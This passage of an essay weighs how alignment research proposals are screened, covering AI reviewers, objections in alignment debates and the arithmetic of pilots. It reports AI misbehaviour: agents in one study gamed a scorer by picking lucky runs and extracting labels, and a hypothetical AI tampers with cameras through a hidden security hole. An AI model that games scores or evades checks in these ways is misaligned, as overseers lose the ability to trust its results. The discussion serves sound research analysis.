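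When Kanke showed the proposals to fresh copies of the models, the copies' top choices were less likely than a random pick to be non-obvious pilots that went beyond the original paper. Human grant reviewers have shown a similar preference for familiar ideas, so replacing reviewers with AI models might not remove that bias.

A panel of AI models made all the quality judgments in Kanke's study, and two of them were also among the six models being tested. There was no human comparison. The panel ranked the pilots after seeing the results, which may have favored pilots with a clear positive outcome. The proposing models had been told that every pilot would run, so they had little reason to rank carefully.

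Baig and colleagues provide some direct evidence on safety proposals. They built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had confidently scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where they report that another researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others did about as well as chance. The comparison favours the researchers because they had discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model judged alone.

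When given the original question, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the pairs of proposals that came from different questions, but only 31% of the pairs written for the same question. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions to judge the idea itself. Better instructions or training might fix that, but a model that learned to match these researchers perfectly would also make their mistakes.

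### AI models as a first screen

A more modest task for an AI model is to reject proposals whose experiments could not test their hypotheses. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals for this task, made by removing the results from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. It labels each proposal sound or flawed according to the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers gave the paper. A proposal labelled sound may still describe an idea that doesn't work.

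With an ordinary prompt, twelve AI models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the flawed ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approvals fell to 19.9% of the flawed proposals but also to 36.2% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

The stricter prompt made the models approve fewer proposals but did not, on average, make them better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. The gap between their approval rates for the two groups was about 18 percentage points under the first prompt and 16 under the stricter one. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than most, approving 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the flawed ones under the stricter prompt. Still, using it as the only screen would mean losing about a third of the sound proposals.

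The conference's reviewers had read complete papers, so good results may have raised their scores for soundness. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged flawed, under the ordinary prompt. Only one researcher judged each proposal, and experts disagree with one another, so some of the models' apparent errors may be the researchers' errors. Stronger models have come out since the study.

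The models were much better at catching gross errors. Ho and colleagues rewrote 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 had approved 77% of the originals but approved only 1% of the altered versions. AI may therefore be safe to use for screening out proposals with glaring faults, as long as a person looks at the rest. Human reviewers could well show the same pattern, reliably rejecting very bad proposals but ranking decent ones at close to chance, though nobody has run the equivalent test on safety researchers.

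### Testing applicants for taste

One could also look for people with good research taste and let them decide which ideas to dismiss. MATS tried to test for taste when it selected fellows for summer 2026, by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction and grading their answers. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with mentors' ranked lists of the people they wanted.

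Applicants who scored higher on the taste test were more likely to be ranked by at least one mentor or mentoring team. Of those whose answers exceeded expectations, 47% were ranked, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. In a randomly chosen pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher test score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The general application score, which combined research, technical and soft skills, did about as well. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the first part of the taste test to that score raised the figure by about 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval just includes zero.

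Even this modest link may be partly circular. MATS notes that mentors "looked past the score" for 24 applicants it had flagged for misusing AI tools, so mentors could apparently see the scores and may have ranked some people highly because of them. The flagged applicants' average score was as high as the top group's, which suggests that AI models can write answers that graders like, whether or not the models can choose good research. The test was also optional, and the people who took it had stronger applications on average.

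A mentor's ranking is a judgement about a person, made before that person has done the research. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers how earlier fellows performed, but it has no evaluations yet for the group that took the taste test. Those evaluations would show whether high scorers impress their mentors during the fellowship. To learn whether high scorers are better at dismissing ideas, MATS would also have to record which ideas they rejected and have someone try a few of them.

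## The quick objections used in alignment, and how strong each is

A proposer can't learn what is wrong from a score of 2 out of 5, but critics in public arguments about alignment proposals usually give reasons, and five objections keep coming up. Each depends on premises that a proposer can examine, and is a good reason to reject a proposal only if those premises hold for it.

### "It does not touch the hard part"

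In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects that an AI system's capabilities will at some point start to work in situations far from its training, while whatever kept it aligned will not carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn and considers it the hard part of alignment. He compares it to humans inventing birth control even though evolution selected them for having children.

A researcher who accepts this can screen proposals quickly by asking whether a project would help with the sharp left turn if it fully succeeded. The answer doesn't depend on how likely the project is to succeed. For example, Soares doubted the hypothesis alignment researcher John Wentworth was pursuing, that very different minds come to use the same concepts, or "natural abstractions", but he welcomed the work because success would solve a large part of the problem.

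Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, was harsher. In 2021 he described most work in the field as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, complained that such verdicts put off newcomers and did nothing to help people fix the flaws Yudkowsky saw. After a long exchange with Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger, Shimi decided that he had partly misread the verdict as calling the work worthless, when it meant that the work might be interesting but did not bring a solution much closer. Readers can easily miss this difference in a short dismissal. It matters because people should stop doing worthless work, but work that is merely insufficient may still be the best available.

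One can make the same objection without expecting a sudden change. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* rejects Yudkowsky's general pessimism but argues that barely anyone is working on the core difficulty, which is that current techniques need people to supervise models, and people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably.

The objection fails when a proposal has a different aim. Soares criticised a plan to train AI systems to be truthful, and the relevant appendix's main author replied that truthfulness training was not a plan for solving the central problems. The appendix says that such training would run into many of the same difficulties. Truthfulness also appealed partly as a goal for AI governance, which Soares's criticism did not address.

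It also fails if the supposed hard part never arrives. Soares criticised the views of both Rohin Shah and Ngo. Shah thinks the sharp left turn is unlikely and works on the situations he does expect, while Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%. Suppose a method works well unless the sharp left turn happens, in which case it is useless. At Ngo's 20%, the method keeps 80% of its expected value. Someone 95% sure of the turn would expect it to keep only 5%, and so could apply the same rule as Ngo and reach the opposite decision about the project.

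Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), answered Soares at length. He recommends working on the hardest difficulties one can describe concretely, and thinks researchers should keep some hope for a direction until they can point to the specific place where it fails. He thought Soares's sense of the hard part had had little contact with experiments or formal reasoning, and was probably too imprecise to guide the choice of research. He had tried to make the worry precise himself, by listing four ways an AI might gain capabilities other than directly from training:

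- It might search internally for better hypotheses or policies.
- Patterns of thought inside the network might compete, so that those that gain power spread.
- It might reason about how to think better.
- It might run new algorithms with alignment problems of their own.

Christiano considered whether ARC's approach could cope with each. He found some real problems but nothing that clearly defeated it.

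Wentworth defended the quick dismissal. He argued that researchers who study many strategies soon notice similar bottlenecks, well before they can describe them precisely, and should then mostly ignore strategies that don't address those bottlenecks, apart from occasional spot checks. In his view, waiting for a concrete description wastes time, and it doesn't work at all if finding the description is the hard part. Christiano replied that he would agree if the sharp left turn summarized a pattern of observed failures. But he said the strategies he knew of all failed for more basic reasons, which he could describe, so there were no examples to draw the pattern from.

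As his reply suggests, it is reasonable to expect a critic who says a proposal misses the hard part to name earlier proposals that failed because of it. Soares can fairly answer that nobody will see examples of the sharp left turn until it happens, but then his objection is only as strong as the argument that the change will be sudden.

### "I can describe how it fails"

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano builds his research around the concrete failure story. He wants a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story where the AI ends up deceiving people and resisting correction, so he alternates between proposing methods and trying to tell such stories. One plausible story rules a method out, and so does a story in which the method produces systems that can't compete with unaligned ones.

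His first example is an AI that predicts what its cameras will record if it takes certain actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that will get high ratings. In the failure story, the AI's model of the world is better than the raters'. Some plans gain it influence in ways no rater would notice, such as through a security hole hidden in a configuration file. It could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a scene more attractive than any real outcome. The AI picks this plan because it would get the highest rating.

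Giving the raters AI assistants, as in debate, might not solve this. The AI may have learned its model of the world by fitting huge amounts of video, a process too complex to break into pieces an assistant could do. The model would also predict things no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running, and the assistants would be unable to extract that information. People would then have to trust the model blindly or give up a very useful system.

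Christiano next considered searching only for models of the world that people can understand. His story of how this could fail involved an AI that simulates the world at the level of atoms. He then noticed that the story contradicted itself, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. But he found a consistent version, in which the AI uses concepts that are simpler than atoms but still alien to people, so he went back to improving the method.

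Christiano could find the mistake in his own failure story because, unlike a bare feeling that a plan is doomed, it had steps to check, as did the counterexamples in the ELK contest. If a failure story holds up, the proposer also learns what the next version of the plan has to handle. Telling one is usually quicker than running experiments to find out how a method behaves, so it can be part of even a fast screen.

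The method still depends on intuition, though. Shah pointed out that one story seems to fit every proposal: the designers overlook a situation in which the rule the AI has learned breaks down, and disaster follows. Christiano replied that he starts from stories like this and adds detail by asking what the AI learned, why training would produce it, and why it leads to catastrophe. He can't specify everything, so after a limited number of questions he accepts the story as plausible enough. Shah didn't object to this, but he didn't think he could apply the method himself because he couldn't reproduce Christiano's sense of which stories count.

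A good failure story refutes the claim that a method is safe whatever happens, but it is a much weaker reason to stop working on the method, because a plausible failure may be unlikely or far off. Christiano thought the camera story was "pretty likely eventually" but far from certain. Training on human feedback failed his test, yet it is part of the largest area of alignment work today. He wanted theoretical and experimental work done in parallel, partly because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter.

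### "There is no compelling insight"

Ngo (2022), in *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, bases his objection on the history of science. He argues that solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights, and suggests that people who have made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the idea behind it in an intuitively compelling way. Listeners need only believe that the idea would be a big insight if true, even if they doubt that it solves the problem. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes this test even for someone who can't follow the equations.

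Ngo then applied the test to ideas in alignment, including Eric Drexler's expectation that developers will train models for limited tasks and combine them for more complex ones. Another was functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its whole decision procedure, including in other agents' predictions of it. Ngo thought this theory had the depth he was looking for but did not directly address alignment. He judged none of his candidates powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem, but thought they might help if alignment turns out to be easy.

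Ngo's main premise is that alignment is adversarial. He expects that, by default, the optimisation that makes a system generally intelligent also pushes it towards misalignment. In most of machine learning, people who try loosely motivated ideas often get measurable improvements, but he thinks that in alignment they are more likely to end up with a proposal whose flaw they can no longer see.

He offered some counterexamples himself. When Alan Turing first described his abstract computing machine, a listener could reasonably have wondered whether it was an insight or just a complicated mess. Physicists at first saw quantisation, the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts, as a trick to make the equations work.

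Shimi added that an insight often looks compelling only afterwards. On one reading, Galileo had to change what people meant by rest and motion before a moving Earth made sense, and his contemporaries may have seen this as changing the rules. Shimi expects that most great solutions came from earlier, partly wrong steps that would have failed Ngo's test. Ngo liked the criticism, but replied that Darwin and Einstein had their big insights months or years before they had mature theories. He said he would be pretty happy if his post only got people to say whether they were claiming a likely solution or following the best lead they had.

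Drexler objected to the premise. He regards alignment as engineering, and engineers got from vacuum tubes to nanoscale electronics by improving and combining many components, so it would have been a mistake to ask which one solved the hard problem. He also said he had never put forward his model as a solution to alignment. As with truthfulness, the critic had judged an idea against a claim its proponent did not make.

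Ngo's heuristic is therefore useful when someone announces a solution. Anyone who says a method will align superhuman systems should be able to identify the insight that solves the hard part of the problem. The heuristic is much less useful for choosing which directions to start, because that insight may be what the research is supposed to find.

### "If it were that simple, someone would have done it"

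Chris Leong argued against this objection in 2023. When he first became interested in alignment, people believed that only geniuses could make progress, and he thought this belief still led researchers to overcomplicate things. He listed recent advances that used simple tools. In one, researchers trained a basic classifier to detect whether a language model had lied from only its answers to follow-up questions. The classifier worked across different models. In another, researchers steered a model by recording its internal activations for a concept and adding them to its activations in later runs.

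Leong's leading example was contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to truth. It trains a linear probe, without labels, to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one and are not close to one half. The method was less successful than Leong had hoped, but he still defended calling the work brilliant.

The objection treats the lack of a known simple solution as evidence that none exists. How strong this evidence is depends on how many people have really looked. Let q be the prior probability that a simple solution exists, and p the chance that any one person who looks for it would find it. If n people have looked independently and found nothing, the probability that it exists falls to

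q(1 − p)ⁿ ÷ [q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q]

In an invented example, an idea starts with a 20% chance of working, and each person who tries it has a 5% chance of succeeding if it does work. After three people have tried and failed, the probability that it works is still about 18%, but after sixty it is about 1%. People who dismissed the idea without trying it don't count towards these totals, so if all sixty assumed that someone else had tested it, their failure to find anything is not evidence against it.

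Leong makes a similar distinction. He thinks the simple methods worked partly because neural networks store many features in a nearly linear form, and partly because recent models are powerful and easy to steer. Earlier researchers did not have such models. In agent foundations, he thinks people have known about the problems for long enough that they would probably have found any simple solutions. Even so, one participant in a separate discussion pointed out that a simple answer can be hard to find if there are very many places to look.

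Commenters on Leong's post mostly raised a different doubt. One asked whether the methods would scale, whether some would make models more capable, and whether they could handle a deliberately deceptive model. Another thought the field had been lucky that language models were fairly well behaved, and expected more trouble once developers trained them to plan and act. Leong agreed that the methods were still very far from what the field needs. He valued them as a baseline that helps researchers see where the real difficulties are, but acknowledged that some could be a trap if people relied on them and they then stopped working.

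These doubts about whether a simple method is enough are no reason to think that somebody has already tried it. Anyone can check that with a literature search and perhaps a few days of experiments.

### "Nothing singles this idea out"

In 2022 Alex Turner, drawing on a habit he had picked up from Quintin Pope, argued that a research direction needs evidence in its favour before anyone considers it. His example was building an AI that fills the world with as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky had suggested this as an easier version of alignment, since diamond is much simpler to define than human values. The proposed approaches used AIXI (an idealised mathematical agent that no computer could run) and its relatives. Turner accepted that these were clever ideas but objected that nobody had given enough evidence to pick them out from all the other things one might think about.

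Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible approaches will work. Evidence that makes one of them ten times as likely as each of the others still gives it only about a 1% chance of being the right one. Most of the work of finding the right approach is narrowing down the 1,000, and a proposer who starts by describing one favourite has skipped that work.

Turner and Pope wanted alignment researchers to start with minds that exist, by studying how people form values. Some people care about diamonds, so there must be an explanation of how a mind comes to do so, but nobody knows whether AIXI could care about them.

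One critic replied that many researchers had already considered how humans come to care about one another and concluded that the mechanisms would not carry over to AI, partly because people have roughly similar power and often treat much weaker creatures badly. Pope answered that nobody could know this without understanding the mechanisms in detail. By analogy, no bird can lift a ton, but aircraft that use the same principles of flight can.

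Another critic said that the problems Turner had dismissed follow naturally from other lines of reasoning. Turner then added a note to his post saying that there might be valid reasons to study them, and that he objected only that the original text had jumped to them without enough evidence. This objection can lead a reviewer to dismiss a good research direction when the proposer has good evidence but leaves it out, because a reviewer who spends six minutes on the proposal will not find that evidence.

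Soares used the diamond problem to explain the hard part of alignment, and said that solving it would be an enormous advance. So one common objection counts in favour of this direction and another counts against it. A reviewer who can choose among the five objections could find a reason to reject almost any research direction.

Demanding evidence in advance is especially hard on new ideas, because a pilot is often the only way to get it. Turner allowed that a confused researcher can learn from exploring a guess, as long as they remember that it is probably wrong. Preferring examples that already exist also has limits, since there are no superhuman systems to study yet and human minds may not be a good guide to them. The objection is strongest when a proposer wants several people to work on an idea for years and can't say why they chose it over the alternatives.

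### Whether partial solutions count

Most of these objections show, at best, that a proposal would not solve alignment by itself. A critic needs a further argument to conclude that nobody should work on the proposal. One researcher complained that Yudkowsky's best-known list of reasons for pessimism jumps from "approach X to alignment doesn't obviously solve it" to the claim that nobody can solve alignment in time.

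Whether that further step is justified depends on how partial methods combine. Suppose developers use three checks, each of which catches 70% of dangerous behaviour. If the checks fail independently, only 2.7% gets past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), and a fourth imperfect check would reduce this further. But if the same 30% gets past every check because the model has learned to fool all of them, a fourth check of the same kind adds nothing. The sharp left turn would cause this kind of shared failure. Someone who expects it can consistently dismiss many partial methods that would look valuable to someone who expects separate, ordinary failures.

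People also disagree about how hard alignment is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls this a major reason experts disagree, and discusses a diagram by Olah that sorts the possibilities into five levels of difficulty, including the steam engine and the Apollo programme. If alignment is more like building a steam engine, engineers could solve it through repeated improvements. Critics of this comparison reply that a badly built steam engine kills its driver at worst, so the engineers can try again.

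The argument continued in 2026 with *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, which draws alignment progress as a line and aims to make it steeper. It also says that dishonesty and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) remain unsolved. In the discussion, its writer argued that monitoring and evaluations are imperfect but informative, so the gap between how aligned a model looks and how aligned it is is bounded. A critic objected that the graphs "omit the hard part of the problem".

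*Alignment is not solved* makes that objection more precise. Many of today's methods depend on people reading and understanding what models produce. Once models do things people can't follow, researchers would be trying to raise a score on a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust. The post calls this the hard problem and reports little progress on difficult tasks without clear right answers, despite a good part of a year's research in 2025. A proponent can answer this version much more easily than a general reference to the hard part, because anyone can ask whether a proposal depends on readable outputs.

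When Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, he put the chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. If they do, he thinks current work will have gained some time, though probably only months or years, and people will be too busy with emergencies to develop a new approach from scratch. So he wants most researchers to continue with existing methods while a few prepare an alternative. He gives ARC's attempt to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and considers this an exceptional opportunity. Someone who dismissed every project unlikely to solve the whole problem would have rejected it.

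People often defend partial methods by saying that researchers will learn from how those methods fail. Christiano would no longer bet on this, because he thinks a model that hacks a company to get a high score already shows the basic problem. A smarter model could do the same thing to a government. On this point Christiano now sounds more like Soares, who wrote in 2022 that he did not expect much more advance evidence than the field already had.

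A commenter told Christiano that no alignment technique in current use has a realistic chance of scaling further, and that most of what passes for alignment research consists of adjusting the tasks that models train on. Christiano replied that he counts such adjustments as existing methods and is more optimistic that they will help. They did not settle the disagreement, and settling it may take years and much more capable models. ARC's own approach may be quicker to judge, since Christiano thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

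## What a quick screen gains and loses: the arithmetic

Christiano thinks ARC should go ahead with a project that he gives about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. This is consistent, because believing in an idea and working on it are different decisions. In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup separates reasoning about which hypotheses to accept from reasoning about which to pursue, and judges pursuit by its likely consequences. He builds on the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who considered in *Economy of Research* how to divide limited energy, time and money among investigations. A critic who thinks an idea probably won't work therefore still has to say whether it is worth trying.

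### The rule

A group should drop a direction when

p × V < C

where p is the chance that the direction works, given the quick impression, V is its value if it works, and C is the cost of a full trial (enough work to learn whether it succeeds). When there are more worthwhile directions than money, passing this test is not enough. The group should then rank directions by p × V ÷ C and work down the list until the money runs out.

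Bayes' rule gives p from three numbers. One is the base rate b, the share of proposed directions that would work. The others describe the researcher's intuition: its hit rate h is the share of working directions that it passes, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of non-working directions that it passes. Then

chance that a passed direction works = bh ÷ [bh + (1 − b)f]

chance that a dismissed direction works = b(1 − h) ÷ [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

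The numbers here are invented, because nobody knows the real ones for alignment. Suppose 4% of directions would work, and intuition passes 70% of those and 30% of the rest. A direction that passes then has an 8.9% chance of working, and a dismissed one has a 1.8% chance. Both will probably fail, but the direction that passes is about five times as likely to work.

If a full trial takes 10 researcher-months, a direction that passes the quick screen deserves one if success would be worth more than about 113 researcher-months. A dismissed direction deserves one if success would be worth more than 570. The group should therefore rely on its quick impression only when the value of success falls between those two figures.

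### One hundred directions

Now suppose the group has 100 directions, 4 of which would work, and a budget of 200 researcher-months, enough for 20 full trials. Reading all the proposals at six minutes each takes ten hours, which is small enough to ignore.

If the group picks 20 directions at random, it finds an average of 0.8 that work. If it first spends ten hours reading and screens the directions with the intuition just described, it keeps an average of 2.8 that work and 28.8 that don't. It can try 20 of those 31.6, and finds about 1.8 that work, more than twice as many as without the screen.

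That gain depends on the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A screen that passes 40% of the good directions and 40% of the bad ones leaves the mixture unchanged, so the group finds 0.8 again. Experts who do no better than chance at picking the stronger of two ideas would produce the same result if they judged whole directions equally poorly. Under a fixed budget, such a screen does little harm, except that the group may believe it has chosen well.

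A screen can also be worse than useless. If the directions that work tend to look strange, intuition might pass 30% of them and 50% of the others. The group would then find about 0.5 working directions, whereas trying 20 of the directions it dismissed would yield 1.1.

### Pilots, and ordering instead of vetoing

Suppose the group can also run a one-month pilot on any direction, and that 90% of the good directions and 10% of the bad ones pass. Piloting all 100 uses half the budget. About 13 directions pass, 3.6 of which work, and the remaining 100 months are enough for full trials of 10 of them. The group finds about 2.7 working directions, although it can run only half as many full trials as before.

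Intuition still helps if the group uses it to decide what to test first. The group first pilots the 31.6 directions it did not dismiss and runs full trials on the 5.4 that pass. This takes about 86 months and finds 2.5 working directions. The remaining 114 months would go unused if the dismissals were final. Instead, the group can pilot the 68.4 directions it dismissed, then use the last 46 months for full trials of some that pass. This finds about 0.6 more, for a total of about 3.2.

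| How the group spends 200 researcher-months | Working directions found |
|---|---|
| Full trials of 20 directions picked at random | 0.8 |
| Full trials of 20 that intuition passed (70% of good, 30% of bad) | 1.8 |
| The same, with intuition no better than chance | 0.8 |
| The same, with misleading intuition (30% of good, 50% of bad) | 0.5 |
| Pilots of all 100, then full trials of 10 that pass | 2.7 |
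| Pilots of only what intuition passed, then stopping | 2.5 |
| The same, then returning to the dismissed directions | 3.2 |

The group could do slightly better even than this by running each full trial as soon as a pilot succeeds, because it would never run a pilot without the resources to follow it up. It would then find about 3.4 directions if intuition set the order and 3.1 if the order were random. So once good pilots exist, intuition adds rather little, but using it takes almost no effort.

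Whether the group should return to dismissed directions depends on what else it could do with the budget. Including pilots, finding one working direction takes about 34 months among those that passed the intuitive screen and about 136 among those that were dismissed. If the group had 234 proposals of the same quality instead of 100, it could spend the whole budget on directions that passed and find 5.9 that work, and it would be right never to return to the rest. Since AI models can write proposals by the hundred, this is a serious argument for treating a dismissal as final. The argument fails if the new proposals work less often than the old ones, or if they are mostly variations on the same few ideas.

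Pilots also have to be short. If each took five months, piloting directions in random order would find only 1.1 good ones, which is worse than using intuition without pilots. Piloting only those that looked good on intuition would find 2.4, and the money would run out before the group reached any it had dismissed. Agent foundations may have this problem, since a one-month experiment can rarely expose the faults in a new definition of agency. Putting a direction last then amounts to rejecting it, so the accuracy of the first impression matters much more.

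### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that intuition and pilots make independent errors. But the same person may dismiss an idea and then design its pilot, and whatever made the idea look hopeless may also make the pilot unfair. If pilots passed only a third of the good directions that intuition had dismissed, going back to the dismissed directions one at a time would add 0.3 working directions instead of 0.8. Having someone who likes the idea design the pilot may help.

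The figures also give every working direction the same value. Suppose instead that one of the four is worth 100 units and the other three are worth 1 each. Picking 20 at random gives each direction a 20% chance of a trial, for an average of 20.6 units. Now suppose that intuition passes 70% of the ordinary good directions but only 20% of the very valuable one, because it looks strange. The group then finds an average of 1.5 working directions, compared with 0.8 when picking at random, but it gains only about 14 units because the valuable direction's chance of a trial has fallen to 13%.

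A screen improves a direction's chance of a trial only if it passes directions of that kind more often than directions overall, which here means more than 31% of the time. If a few unusual ideas hold most of the value, a group with excellent judgement about ordinary proposals could still lose by screening with it.

A group can avoid much of this loss by using intuition to decide which directions to test first, rather than which to rule out. If it dismisses directions by intuition and pilots only the rest, it has an 18% chance of finding the valuable one. If it then goes back and pilots the dismissed directions one at a time, the chance rises to about 75%, almost as high as with pilots in random order. Few groups will have the money to go back to everything, but they could reserve a share of their pilots for dismissed ideas that would be very valuable if they worked.

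### Choosing what to test first

A good pilot tests the part of a research direction most likely to fail. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt discusses how to order the parts of a project when all of them must succeed. Many people start with the easiest part. Steinhardt used to do this too, and often found an obstacle in the hard part that made his earlier work useless. He recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

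In one of his examples, a researcher faces a 12-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a 2-hour task with a 65% chance. If the short task comes first and fails, the researcher saves 12 hours, so this order saves 0.35 × 12 = 4.2 hours on average. The other order saves only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 hours. For projects with many parts, Steinhardt instead gives each task a failure rate,

−ln(chance of success) ÷ time needed

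and does the tasks with the highest rates first. This treats failure as something that can turn up at any moment during a task. The 2-hour task has a rate about 25 times as high as the 12-hour one, so both methods agree here. They can disagree when tasks are closer, and Steinhardt says the probabilities are rough guesses anyway.

He goes further and advises researchers to "de-risk" a project by looking for quick evidence about every part before finishing any of them. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some. Someone building a system from three components can replace the hardest one with a version that cheats, for instance by looking at the test answers. If the whole system performs badly even then, the real component isn't worth building.

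Steinhardt wants researchers to rule out ideas early, but he doesn't think "This doesn't seem like it will work" is enough to rule one out. He treats pessimism about an approach as a good reason to try to show that it must fail. When he tries and cannot, he often becomes more optimistic about it. A failed experiment isn't enough either, since it may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out the idea. He prefers to find out why it failed, because the reason may rule out a whole family of approaches or be easy to avoid.

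A critic who quickly dismisses an idea could follow "it won't work" with the quickest test of that claim. Suppose the critic thinks a probe for lying will detect the topic of the text instead. Testing the probe on a few hundred true and false statements about a single topic would show whether the critic is right, and the proposer would learn something either way.

Steinhardt's evidence that this approach works comes from his own career. He made little progress for over a year before adopting it and afterwards finished a project every four months on average, though he had changed other habits too. His calculations also concern the parts of a single project, where one failure ends the project. Among rival directions, one success may be enough, so a long shot with a large payoff can deserve an early test even when it will probably fail.

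### AI agents make trials cheaper

In the worked example, a veto stops helping once trials are short enough. If a full trial took 2 months instead of 10, the group could try all 100 directions and find all 4 that work. If it tried only the directions its intuition approved, it would find 2.8 and leave 137 months unused. Even choosing at random finds more working directions than the veto once a trial takes less than about 2.9 months.

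AI agents have already brought some alignment experiments well below that cost. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a small model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and researchers try to train a larger model on those labels to perform as well as if the labels had been correct. A score of 1 means the larger model does so, and 0 means it performs no better than the small one. Two of the paper's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of judging which of two chat replies is better, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using a combined 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

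The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. This is rare evidence of false rejections that the researchers would have made if they had vetoed those directions. Calculating their hit rate would also require knowing how many of their favourites failed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, research may need diversity more than taste. Nine agents that were each assigned a different starting direction did much better than nine that chose their own and soon converged on a few approaches.

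The agents also ran pilots without being told to. When they had no set workflow, they tested an idea's main premise with quick experiments and moved to full training only if it held. In early development runs, agents forced by a fixed workflow to take every idea from plan to full training did worse. Having a model write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, partly because many ideas that sounded principled were ineffective.

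The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit answers for scoring any number of times, and some used this to pick lucky runs or to work out the correct labels one by one. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not used to develop it, but another carried over only to mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the noise.

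Costs were lower still in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study of deception and nine other alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of running an agent at roughly $4 an hour and paid human researchers $150 an hour. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, and at roughly 150 methods per failure that comes to $6.40 per method, plus the processor time. A human researcher who spends six minutes judging a proposal costs $15, so for experiments of this kind, dismissing a proposal may cost more than having an agent try it.

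Human guidance about where to start did not help these agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally. Giving five agents different human ideas made no difference either. This conflicts with the April result on assigned directions, although the later agents used a stronger model and all began with a literature survey. In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and how to score it, and neither study measured the harm from choosing those badly.

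The effort that research tasks require at AI companies is falling unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated over this period, so part of the rise may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

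The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A direction that needs much of this engineering will still be expensive to try. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, so cheap trials can add up to a large cost. Researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

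Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied how investors responded when early experiments became cheaper for some start-ups. Investors put small amounts into more companies and were more willing to abandon them. A larger share of funding went to innovations whose prospects investors could judge quickly and cheaply, and a smaller share went to complex technologies whose early experiments cost more and reveal less. Alignment funding could shift in the same way, towards methods that an agent can score overnight and away from questions that need years of theory, even if no one ever dismissed the theory.

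Tests that take fewer resources do not guarantee more discoveries either. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, point out that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge scientific and technological gains. The worked example shows one way this can happen. Suppose pilots take a tenth of the resources but pass 50% of the bad directions instead of 10%. Piloting all 100 directions then finds about 1.3 working ones instead of 2.7, because the group spends most of its full trials on directions that should have failed the pilot.

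### Cheap trials still need a reliable verdict

In the arithmetic so far, a full trial always reveals whether a direction works. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this is not true of much of alignment research. Researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and people may systematically misjudge how much evidence those results provide about the system they care about.

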